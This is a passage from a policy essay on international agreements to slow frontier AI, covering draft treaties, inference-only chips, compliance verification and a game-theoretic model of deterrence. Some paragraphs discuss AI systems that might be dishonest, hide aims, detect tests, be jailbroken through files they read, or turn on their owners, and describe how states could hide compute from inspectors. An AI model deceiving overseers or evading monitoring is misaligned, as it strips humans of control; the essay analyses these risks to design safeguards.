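Some Americans would object that the halt favours authoritarian states. The United States would give up its lead, China would get a veto, and every government would have new powers to track chips and monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers. They reply that the race is worse, because it could put perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence with very little public oversight. This is a good reply if superintelligence is only a few years away. If it is several decades away, the surveillance would burden people from the first day, while the danger it was meant to prevent would be remote. China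 also wouldn't overtake the United States under a halt that bound them both, so on current figures the United States would give up a lead of about seven months.

### Plan A

Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction, would slow AI development while letting people have most of AI's benefits. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. AI systems continue to improve for several years, but the governments forbid an intelligence explosion. By 2035 the systems can do the work of top human experts faster and more cheaply, and the two countries pause development at that level.

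The pause is for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. Huge numbers of expert-level AI systems do much of this research. The plan restarts development in 2040 but allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved. Thomas Larsen, a member of the project, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the transition should take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

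In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, says companies would also publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres, while customers' conversations would remain private. This disclosure would help safety researchers, make secret violations harder, and let other companies and countries catch up. Kokotajlo wants them to catch up because he fears that a few chief executives or one president could control all the most capable systems.

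The last principle is that the parties should be able to undo what they build. Compute would keep growing during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, the race might resume with ten or a hundred times as much compute. Each side would therefore be able to destroy the data centres the other had built since the agreement. Each might have a remote kill switch for the other's data centres, or the data centres might be in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where destroying them would be less likely to start a world war.

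Each government would regulate its own companies, and the others would be able to check that it did. There would be no global regulator. Kokotajlo expects the two sides to keep working together after they sign a treaty. He imagines hundreds of officials in constant contact, as American and Soviet officials were during the Second World War, when the Soviet Union was also spying on the Manhattan Project.

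During the slowdown, governments would use tradable compute quotas to keep economic growth to at most a doubling each year. At that rate, an economy would still be 32 times as large after five years. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans would have jobs, and a citizens' dividend would support people who had lost their jobs.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the plan avoids the hardest part of the bargain. It would give China American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would find unacceptable. But if the United States kept a decisive advantage, Beijing would see the agreement as containment. Kokotajlo's best answer, in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, is that the leader has its own reasons to slow down. He thinks AI could turn on the country that owns it, which nuclear weapons are very unlikely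 to do, and could enable a president to become a dictator, which would be hard with nuclear weapons. This may explain why the United States would give up some of its advantage, but not how much.

He now favours regulating AI domestically first, then inviting China to match those rules. Domestic regulation would also slow the Chinese developers who copy American models. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes starting with a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to run models for customers.

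A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that if a government really believed superintelligence was coming and was this dangerous, it would probably take over the AI companies. The plan needs several independent companies, so a takeover could defeat one of its main aims even if the slowdown succeeded.

Other critics think the plan is unnecessary or far too weak. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly, dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity, though a slowdown could be worthwhile even if the chance of that were only 10%. People who want a complete shutdown have a stronger complaint, because Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A. They argue that governments able to agree to such a plan could presumably also agree to dismantle the chip factories.

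Kokotajlo replies that every alternative is worse. He doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade without help, but thinks a billion honest expert-level AI systems working at 100 times human speed plausibly could in a few years. The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the systems would be honest. Scher and colleagues warn that early systems of this kind might be neither aligned nor controllable, and that more capable ones would be better at the research but also more dangerous. Plan A uses the extra time well if expert-level systems can safely do alignment research, but if they can't, the countries would have stopped at a capability level that was already too high.

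### Whether to stop early or late

The level at which a pause begins also affects how long a country that cheats would need to reach dangerous capabilities. *AI breakout time*, a LessWrong post, points out that each generation of models speeds up the development of the next, so the last fifth of the way to those capabilities should take less time than the fifth before it. A country that broke a pause at expert level would have less far to go, and much better AI to help it, than one that broke a pause at a lower level. This favours the Scher draft over Plan A, though a lower limit also forgoes more of AI's benefits.

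Growth in compute complicates the timing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that pauses for 12 months and can then catch up because it has more compute. In the paper's main scenario, a pause at the start adds 0.028 to total risk exposure during the wait and removes 0.201 afterwards. The wait adds little because the developer's existing model isn't very dangerous. The added and removed exposure are equal if the pause begins 12.8 months in. A later pause increases total exposure because the developer spends the year with a more dangerous model.

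These figures assume, among other things, that risk rises only in proportion to the speed of progress. If doubling the speed more than doubled the risk, the rush to catch up afterwards could make even an early pause harmful. This is the usual worry about a compute overhang, a stock of unused compute that allows very fast progress once a pause ends. Plan A calls for destroying the new data centres if the agreement fails for this reason.

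### Chips that run models but can't practically train them

The October proposal would require factories to stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Inference means running a trained model, for example to answer a question, and it needs fewer kinds of operation than training. A chip that restricted the other operations could still run existing models efficiently, but training a new one would be impractical even with a very large number of these chips. The chips could also block any model that had not passed a safety test.

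Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday told Nautilus that a handful of governments could enforce this because the chip supply chain is so concentrated. One Dutch company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one German company makes the mirrors for those machines. Existing chips are a harder problem, because governments would have to find and register most of them, then check that nobody was using them for training. Fithian thinks cheating at the necessary scale would be very difficult, partly because all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

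Supporters of this design could put more emphasis on how it would reduce the overhang. Under Plan A, chips that can train models keep accumulating during the slowdown. If factories made only inference chips for ten years, there would be few new training chips to switch on when the pause ended. Some overhang would remain, because part of modern training involves having a model attempt problems repeatedly, and inference chips could do that part.

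*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates inference-only chips as moderately feasible and estimates that they would take one to four years. It adds that people could probably adapt some of today's inference chips for training with little effort, so designers would have to make new ones deliberately bad at training.

Better algorithms could undermine the ten-year pause before it ended. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, a training run that now takes 100,000 chips would take about two after ten years. Progress would probably be slower if researchers couldn't test their ideas in large training runs. But much slower progress would still be enough to make a few thousand hidden chips dangerous, so a ten-year pause would probably need some of the Scher draft's restrictions on research.

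A ban on further training also might not make existing models safe. It would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that if somebody has already trained a dangerous system, governments have to control how people run it. Chips that ran only approved models would help if the approval was reliable. The chips would also stop AI systems from training their successors, but the systems could still look for better algorithms to use later.

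This also affects the Scher draft, because it mostly limits training. The draft dates from 2025 and assumes that running the models available then would not obviously speed up AI research much. Amodei's account of this year makes that assumption look less safe.

Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part. He and Fithian consider only the case in which each country wants to pause if it is confident the other is pausing, which is an assurance game. A sceptic who thinks either government would rather win the race could therefore accept everything they say about chips and still consider the pause infeasible. They reply that serious cyberattacks could quickly change what governments consider reasonable.

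### Building it together

Members of a joint project would not race each other because they would be working together. The usual precedent is Intelsat, which eleven countries founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. The United States was far ahead in the technology, and the other members accepted an unequal arrangement to get access to it. The American company Comsat managed the system and began with 61% of the votes. The terms guaranteed that its share would stay above half, however many countries joined.

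These terms were explicitly interim. The members agreed to negotiate permanent ones within several years, and did so between 1969 and 1971. Under the definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40% of the board's votes, so the United States gave up its majority. Comsat also gradually lost its role as manager. Intelsat had therefore begun work before its members settled how to share control.

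Forethought's preferred AGI project, with its temporary terms, has a similar structure. The comparison is encouraging, but satellites never gave the United States the power to ignore its partners. A superintelligence might give that power to whichever country physically controlled it. The other members would be better protected if the data centres were in several countries and no member could run the system alone.

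Intelsat also didn't include the Soviet Union, which stayed out and set up a competing organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Two projects to build superintelligence would be in a race, unlike two satellite networks, which could coexist. Finke warns that a project for the whole world could become more powerful than any of the states that created it. Few governments would want that. A joint project is therefore most plausible among allies, who would still need a separate agreement with China.

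### What would persuade others to join

Countries with little chance of building superintelligence still have chips, engineers and places to put data centres, so a coalition needs to give them a reason to join. In the Scher draft, members could use AI chips under supervision, and non-members would lose access to them. Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, states without nuclear weapons similarly accept inspections in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power.

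The leading countries could offer more, such as money, military protection or access to advanced models. Sharing benefits differs from sharing power. If the United States let another country use last year's best model through a monitored connection, hospitals there could benefit and the balance of power would hardly change. If it handed over the weights of its best model or gave the country a veto over training the next one, it would be sharing power.

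Benefits are easier to offer, but the provider can usually take them back. Suppose a country gives up something worth 10 to join and is promised benefits worth 2 a year. If there is a 10% chance each year that the provider cuts them off, the country can expect 20 in total (2 divided by 0.1) and should join. If the chance is 50%, it can expect only 4 and should stay out. A provider would have the most to share once it had a decisive advantage, but its promises would also be worth the least then.

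That is why benefits alone might not persuade a country such as China to give up its own frontier programme. Plan A offers China shared research, which is much closer to sharing power and can't easily be withdrawn. This would make the offer more credible to China, but it is also why Friedman expects Washington to reject it.

### When the limits would end

The Scher draft has no expiry date. It suggests that governments might lift the limits once alignment researchers had several years of success, experts agreed that the methods would work for superintelligence, and there were strong controls on misuse and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. These are reasonable conditions, but governments could argue for years about whether they had been met.

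Finke compares possible conditions for ending a limit on training compute, assuming China and NATO members have signed. A good condition should reflect the real level of risk even when companies try hard to satisfy it, and everyone should be able to tell when it has been met. It should also leave states enough sovereignty. The table gives Finke's ratings.

| Condition for lifting limits | Reflects the real risk | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty |
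|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

Every condition for ending the limits has drawbacks. A fixed date is clear, but alignment may still be unsolved when it arrives, and companies would spend the last year preparing to race. A lack of incidents might only mean that the limits were working, and someone who wanted to prolong them could cause an incident on purpose. Progress on safety is the right thing to measure, but nobody has settled how to measure it.

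Even a precise condition for lifting the limits could be unreliable. For example, a treaty might lift them once paid testers fail to make a capable model produce harmful output. In an experiment that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours on a system and none defeated its safeguards in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test would have lifted its limits too soon. Stricter conditions might require a mathematical proof that a system meets its safety requirements, or a complete explanation of how it produces its outputs, but many developers doubt that such proofs are achievable for useful systems.

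A vague condition for ending the limits weakens an agreement from the start. Suppose the limits end when experts agree that superintelligence would be safe, and an American panel says yes but a Chinese panel disagrees. The Americans may suspect that China is using the delay to catch up, and the Chinese may suspect that American companies have influenced the American panel. If one side resumes training, it will say the condition has been met, and the other will call this a breach. Both can foresee this dispute when they sign, so each has a reason to keep a secret programme ready. A state considering joining also wouldn't know how long it would be giving up frontier AI.

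Finke proposes starting the limits immediately and settling the exit conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, which the parties would have to accept. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The precedent is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments agreed to study the ozone layer before they set limits in the Montreal Protocol. The AI agreement would set limits first because AI moves too fast to leave unrestricted during the study.

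A state could withdraw from Finke's agreement with four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its interests. He chose this period because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and members might need to respond to an outsider building one. The Scher draft requires 12 months' notice, which would give the remaining members more warning but make a member that feared an outsider wait much longer to leave.

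If the parties can't agree, the limits in Finke's proposal eventually lapse, so a country that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. In the Scher draft the limits stay, so either the United States or China could keep them in place long after the danger had passed. Finke would reduce the stakes of each decision by raising the compute limit in steps. Each increase would allow only somewhat more capable systems, and the parties could see how those behaved before agreeing to the next one.

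## How compliance could be checked

A compute limit that rises in steps, like every other limit in these proposals, works only if each side can tell whether the other is complying. Inspectors would have to check that a country's declared chips aren't doing forbidden work, and that it has no undeclared chips that could do that work instead. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in roughly this way. Most verification methods help much more with one task than with the other.

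### Declarations and chip records

An agreement would probably start with declarations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that anyone with a cluster larger than 16 H100s must report it to their own government. A declaration proves little by itself, since a government that was cheating would leave its secret sites off the list. But if inspectors later find a large AI data centre that isn't on the list, they don't have to establish what it was for, because the omission is itself a breach.

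Inspectors would then compare the declarations with records of how many chips exist. This is possible because few companies make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the most advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory they need. If the manufacturers' records show that a country received two million chips and it has declared 1.9 million, inspectors would look for the other 100,000.

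These records work best for new chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Smuggling and theft could add to that number, but a secret factory probably couldn't for now because advanced chips are too hard to make.

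Chips could also help prove where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method in which servers in known places send a chip a message and time its reply. A reply that arrives within two milliseconds shows that the chip is less than 300 km away, because no signal travels faster than light. Each chip signs its replies with a secret key. A cheat who extracted the key could have another machine answer from the declared location, and it isn't clear that current chips are secure enough to prevent this.

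IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that the government, the exporter or an accredited independent auditor could check compliance for chips that the United States exports, but no system for accrediting such auditors exists yet.

### Satellites and power meters

Governments can use satellites they already have to look for undeclared data centres without anyone's permission. The most useful sign is cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s give off about 10 megawatts (MW) of heat but fit into a building of 2,000 square metres, roughly the size of a supermarket. A row of cooling towers stands out because buildings that small rarely have any.

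Small data centres can be hard to spot by satellite. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and needs only ordinary air conditioning. When Joshua Clymer tested software that recognises data centres in satellite images, it found every one above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that. The 10 MW threshold rests on this one analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

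Electricity records could also help inspectors find AI data centres, which use a lot of power day and night. Smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines do too, so the records can only suggest where to look. Inspectors would also need electricity companies in the suspected country to cooperate. A government could avoid the grid by generating its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

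Sites are harder to detect if a government hides them, for example underground or inside a factory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could then rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

### What a hidden cluster could do

Suppose that an agreement forbids a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and that each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is about 40% of an H100's top speed, which is realistic because chips spend much of a training run waiting for data. In 100 days, one chip would perform about 3.46 × 10²¹ operations. Finishing the run in that time would therefore take

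(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (3.46 × 10²¹) ≈ 145,000 chips.

At 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its supporting equipment, the site would need roughly 200 MW, which should make it easy to find by satellite. A cheat with 10,000 hidden chips would need only 14 MW, but the run would take about four years.

Better algorithms would shorten that time. The table assumes that they continue to cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, and that the cheat uses the best algorithms available when the run starts.

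| Start of run | Operations needed | Time on 10,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Power for those chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 years | 145,000 | 200 MW |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 16 months | 48,000 | 68 MW |
| In two years | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 5 months | 16,000 | 23 MW |
| In three years | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 8 weeks | 5,400 | 7.5 MW |

The cheat would do best to wait about 16 months and then train for 11, finishing in 27 months instead of 48. After three years, even a site that could finish the run in 100 days would use less than 10 MW, the level at which satellites can reliably detect it. An agreement that limited only chips would therefore get harder to verify every year.

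A cheat might also have more than 10,000 chips. If one government secretly held all of the roughly one million chips that may be unaccounted for, and could make them work together efficiently, it could finish the original run in about two weeks. This is very unlikely, because the chips probably have many different owners and linking a hundred hidden sites would slow them down. But chips that companies have already sold are still a serious problem. If inspectors could find nearly all of them when an agreement began, and track every new one from the factory, they would have much less need to search for secret sites later.

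The example covers only training from scratch. A cheat who started from an existing model could need much less computation.

### On-site inspection

At a declared site, inspectors can count the chips, check their identification numbers and compare the building's power use with what that many chips should need. They can also install cameras and monitor everything that goes in or out. Governments could start using these familiar methods quickly. The power comparison is less reliable if a site mixes old and new chips. A more serious limit is that counting chips doesn't reveal what they are being used for, since a hall of chips answering customers' questions looks much like one training a forbidden model.

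To check an undeclared site, inspectors need the right to enter at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors this right at any facility in any member state, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that no member has ever invoked this provision. It may deter cheating so well that nobody needs to use it, or governments may find it too confrontational.

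AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes much more intrusive inspections, which would need no new technology. The US and China would place inspectors inside each other's AI companies. The inspectors could read code, staff messages, experiment logs and chip-use records, and question employees. They could then check rules that can't be verified by counting chips, such as limits on how long AI agents may work without supervision or which skills a company may train into its models.

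Letting a rival state's inspectors read AI companies' code would expose the companies' secrets. The essay replies that those secrets already leak, because employees change jobs and governments can spy on the companies or bribe insiders. That is partly true, but a rival that relies on slow, incomplete leaks still learns less than one that can read all the code. The essay also compares its plan to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's warheads. Unlike counting warheads, reading an AI company's code could teach inspectors how to build a better version of what they are inspecting.

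A government that wanted to cheat could also have a company omit forbidden work from its logs. Inspectors would notice only if they had an independent count of the chips and the power those chips used. Such inspection therefore seems most plausible in an emergency, when both governments fear the race more than they value their companies' secrets.

### Devices that record work so that inspectors can re-run it

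Inspectors could learn what chips are doing without reading everything a company has. As the chips worked, the data centre would save records of the code, the data and the state of the model. For each record, it would give inspectors a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from the record. The string doesn't reveal the record, but it would no longer match if anyone changed the record later. Inspectors would choose random samples of the recorded work, and a computer both sides trusted would re-run them. A different result would suggest the record was false.

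If a share *f* of the records is false and inspectors re-run *n* of them, their chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1% are false, 300 samples give a 95% chance. If only 0.1% are false, inspectors need about 3,000 samples for the same chance.

The records must also account for most of the work the chips could have done. The forbidden run in the example would take about 350 million chip-hours. A declared site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours available each year, so inspectors could rule out the run by accounting for a little over 60% of those hours. Under the Scher draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations, a forbidden run would take only about 700,000 chip-hours, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9% of the site's time. A lower limit keeps a cheat further from dangerous capabilities, but inspectors can leave much less chip time unaccounted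 for.

Inspectors could check that the records were complete by attaching sensors that measure power use, or devices that copy the data passing between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would capture everything entering or leaving a cluster, so that nobody would have to trust the individual chips. The gateway is only a schematic design so far, and it wouldn't determine whether the recorded work was allowed.

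Security features inside the chips could show inspectors more. But *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that nobody can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. China might reasonably worry that an American chip with a built-in monitor also contained a secret way to spy on China or switch the chip off. Separate monitoring devices can be simpler, and both countries could watch a factory make them.

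Another option is to limit the connections between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could still carry the text that a model receives and produces, but training one model across many groups involves exchanging far more data. Training methods that exchange less data would weaken this limit.

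A determined cheat could try to disguise training as ordinary use of a model (inference). *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* expresses confidence that checks on inference could substantially slow training if they met any one of several demanding standards. The checks could account for more than 95% of the chips' computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes so that training couldn't build on earlier results, or re-compute enough of the output to reduce the capacity for hidden messages below 0.01%. The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards.

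### Interviews and whistleblowers

Whistleblowers can reveal a site too small for a satellite to notice, or explain what a known site is really doing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already runs a programme that gives informants 10 to 30% of the money it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to informants and their families.

If each person who knows about a secret project has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that at least one person will report it when 100 people know, but only an 18% chance when ten know. The real chances would not be independent, because a government would choose loyal people and threaten them all. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but they don't know how effective the programmes would be. Inspectors could also interview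 people, but they may not be able to tell when somebody is lying, and scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable enough for screening.

AI could make these methods less useful. If AI systems replaced most of the staff on a secret project, fewer people would know enough to report it.

### Why limits on research are harder to check

Limits on research could slow the algorithmic improvements that make hidden clusters more dangerous each year, but research leaves much less evidence than a large training run. Scher cites Peter Barnett's study of how much computation researchers used to develop the algorithmic advances in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them needed fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ operations. At the speed in the example above, eight chips could do that in less than four days. The draft treaty wouldn't require anyone to declare a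 cluster of that size, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small.

Forbidden research is also difficult to define. An inspector can count chips without knowing what they are for, but a faster way to train a medical model might also be a faster way to train a superintelligence. Scher deliberately leaves open what an agreement should ban, and inspectors can't know what to look for until negotiators decide.

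Two features of AI research make restrictions on it look more enforceable. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need large clusters to test them. Fairly few people can advance frontier AI, plausibly thousands or tens of thousands. Scher guesses that if governments made the research illegal, total effort would fall to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative.

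If research effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by about 10% a year instead of two thirds. The cheat with 10,000 hidden chips would then gain nothing by waiting and would still need about four years. So research limits could be very valuable even if inspectors missed many small violations. But progress might not slow in proportion, because the people who continued illegally could be unusually capable or have help from AI systems.

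Scher lists 28 measures that could help enforce research limits. For secret projects, he expects whistleblowers and traditional intelligence work to be the most effective. At known AI companies, software could review code and check what people were asking AI models to do. Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in the training code on large monitored clusters. If a secret team used eight chips to find a better algorithm, it would have trouble using the algorithm on those clusters undetected, but it could still use it on a large cluster that inspectors didn't know about.

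AI systems that can do research would make compliance harder to check. A secret project would no longer need rare experts, only a capable model and the chips to run it, which might be fairly few. Monitoring these AI systems would at least raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of his measures, such as software that records what researchers do on their computers, to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

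### Checking a site without revealing its secrets

*Verification for International AI Governance* describes a neutral data centre that the two sides could build, inspect and guard to check confidential records. An AI company would give its rivals cryptographic commitments to its records while its chips ran, and later send the full records to the site in encrypted form. Computers there would confirm that the records matched the commitments and test whether the work had followed the rules, and only the results would leave the site. The tests could also stay secret so that the company couldn't prepare for them.

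Some AI chips already support confidential computing, which lets a program use data that the computer's owner can't see. This might be enough for a company protecting its customers' data, but it may not withstand a government that has physical access to the chips and years to attack them.

Zero-knowledge proofs could also help. These are mathematical methods of convincing somebody that a claim is true without telling them anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. Your friend holds them behind his back, decides whether to swap them and shows them again, and you say whether he did. You repeat this 20 times. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and your chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. Your friend becomes convinced that the colours differ but never learns what they are.

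Such proofs work best for claims that a computer can check exactly, such as how many operations a training run used. Whether a piece of code counts as forbidden research is more a matter of judgement. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) extends the theory to claims that depend on an outside judgement, such as a doctor's opinion of a confidential medical record. The approach is promising but still far from a device that inspectors could install.

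A trusted AI system might judge compliance. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes two organisations that jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it should answer. The auditor examines all of one organisation's confidential data and asks for anything important that seems to be missing. It then reports its conclusions to both organisations, including how confident it is that nobody restricted or distorted what it saw. The data is then deleted from the auditor's servers.

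Rival governments could rely on an AI auditor only if both knew exactly which system was running and that the hardware couldn't keep the data or secretly send it out. The data would also have to be real and complete. A government could build a convincing set of false records for the auditor to examine, so Forethought suggests starting with prototypes that try to detect whether their surroundings are fake. Commitments to the records, made while the chips were running, would also help, because nobody could rewrite the records afterwards.

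The system would also have to be competent and honest. Scher says that an AI code reviewer must be good at the task, must not try to sabotage the inspection, and must resist jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its instructions. Somebody could hide a jailbreak in the files the system reads. Competence is the easiest of these to test, because testers can give the system known violations to find. Showing that a system has no hidden aim is much harder, particularly if it can tell when it is being tested. A government might also distrust an inspector that its rival had helped to build, much as it might distrust an AI adviser.

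The form of the answer also matters, because a long written report could contain secrets, by accident or design. A yes-or-no verdict reveals much less, but a rival who could ask thousands of questions might still piece together how a model works. The parties would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit their number.

Even a good system would make mistakes. If one of 1,000 sites is cheating, and the system catches 99% of cheats but wrongly accuses 1% of honest sites, it would make about ten false accusations for every true one. An accusation should therefore lead to a closer inspection by people, not directly to a penalty. Forethought considers confidential monitoring technically difficult because the most useful versions may need very high reliability, and suggests trying it first in legal and financial audits.

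### How soon the methods could be ready

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* dates the field to 2020, a month before the release of GPT-3, so the field is still young. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* has the most detailed estimates of how ready the verification methods are. The table gives some of its ratings, with the time governments would need to design and implement each method.

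| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registers of chips and data centres | High | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | High | Under 1 year |
| Spies, whistleblowers and interviews | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of data centre entrances | High | Under 2 years |
| Sensors that record what chips do | High | 1–3 years |
| Timed replies that show a chip's location | High | 2–4 years |
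| Confidential computing | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Secure processors attached to chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

These estimates assume as much political will as the United States had after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings. A high rating means that people basically know how to build something, but it could still be easy to evade.

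Other reviews broadly agree that the methods based on people could come first. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the devices and chip features until researchers make substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states can't yet verify detailed rules on what happens inside data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. It estimates that separate monitoring devices might take only several months to design, build and install, which looks fast given the millions of chips to monitor. The paper predicts that new features inside chips will take several years, and that detailed rules for AI weapons will still be hard to verify after five.

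AI Frontiers says that governments could start now. Much of the disagreement over timing is about how much access governments would allow. Scher and Thiergart also think that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Governments that let foreign inspectors read their companies' code could have fairly strong checks on known companies within months, while those that keep the code secret would probably have to wait years. Neither approach solves the problem of hidden clusters.

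If Amodei is right that swarms of AI agents could become much more dangerous within six to 12 months of September 2026, most of the technical methods would arrive too late for the first agreement, but they could still make a later one less intrusive. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures. The two governments could do this before agreeing on any limits. They could begin by testing monitoring devices in a data centre that does no secret work, and invite each other's engineers to try to fool the devices.

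## Whether rivals would join an agreement and keep it

Even if verification worked, two rivals might refuse to sign an agreement because the burden of checking on each other outweighed the agreement's benefits, or because they would detect cheating too late to respond. The economist Li Gan combined these problems in a model he published in November 2026, *Agreements Have a Clock*. His main result is that a pause in AI development can get harder to sustain every month, even if both sides comply and neither gains on the other.

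### How a follower catches up

The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. It starts when the leader's AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months.

The follower does its own research and also learns from what the leader has already done, which Gan calls diffusion. Each month its capability rises by

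*a* + δ*G*,

where *a* is the progress from its own research, *G* is the gap that remains and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes. Gan sets δ at 10.6%, and diffusion initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress.

If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. This is longer than the six-month lag because, as the gap closes, the follower has less left to copy and must rely mostly on its own slower research. So a leader could pause alone for up to a year without losing first place.

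If both countries race, the model gives an 80% chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause by the leading country alone, with safety research, cuts this to 29%, and a 24-month pause by both cuts it to 7%. These figures are based on the assumption that whichever country finishes first can end the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe is still 79% after the 24-month pause.

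### What deterrence costs

Gan then asks whether both countries would agree to pause. In the simple race game, he gives each country a payoff of 3.2 if it races alone (*T*), 2.5 if both hold back (*R*) and 1 if both race (*P*). Each country therefore gains 1.5 from an agreement, 0.9 from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from lower development costs.

The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, the two countries race. If it accepts, each pays for the monitoring and then either pauses or secretly advances. A country that catches the other in time can restart its own programme, which returns both to the race.

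Suppose monitoring turns up evidence of a breakout at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the response window is *w* months. The chance of catching the cheat in time is then 1 − e^(−*mw*). Cheating doesn't pay if

e^(−*mw*)*T* + (1 − e^(−*mw*))*P* ≤ *R*,

which means that *m* must be at least ln((*T* − *P*)/(*R* − *P*))/*w*. If each unit of monitoring costs a country *k*, an agreement is possible only when

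*k* ln((*T* − *P*)/(*R* − *P*))/*w* ≤ *R* − *P*.

The monitoring needed to deter a breakout must not burden either country more than that country gains from cooperating. If the countries have different payoffs or windows, there must be enough monitoring to deter whichever is harder to deter, and both must be willing to accept it.

Gan sets *k* at 27. The logarithm is 0.383, so the necessary monitoring lowers each country's payoff by about 10.3/*w*, where *w* is the window in months. This loss is no more than the gain of 1.5 as long as the window is at least 6.89 months. At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months and monitoring lowers the payoff by 0.86, leaving each country with 1.64 instead of the 1 it would get from racing.

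This monitoring has only a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time, close to the one-in-three threshold in the simple game. That is enough to make cheating worse than complying on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Monitoring that cut this chance of success to 10% would reduce each country's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. A government that cared more about safety than about average payoffs might therefore refuse an agreement that is workable in the model.

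Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, as in the simple game, so meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it.

### Why the window shrinks

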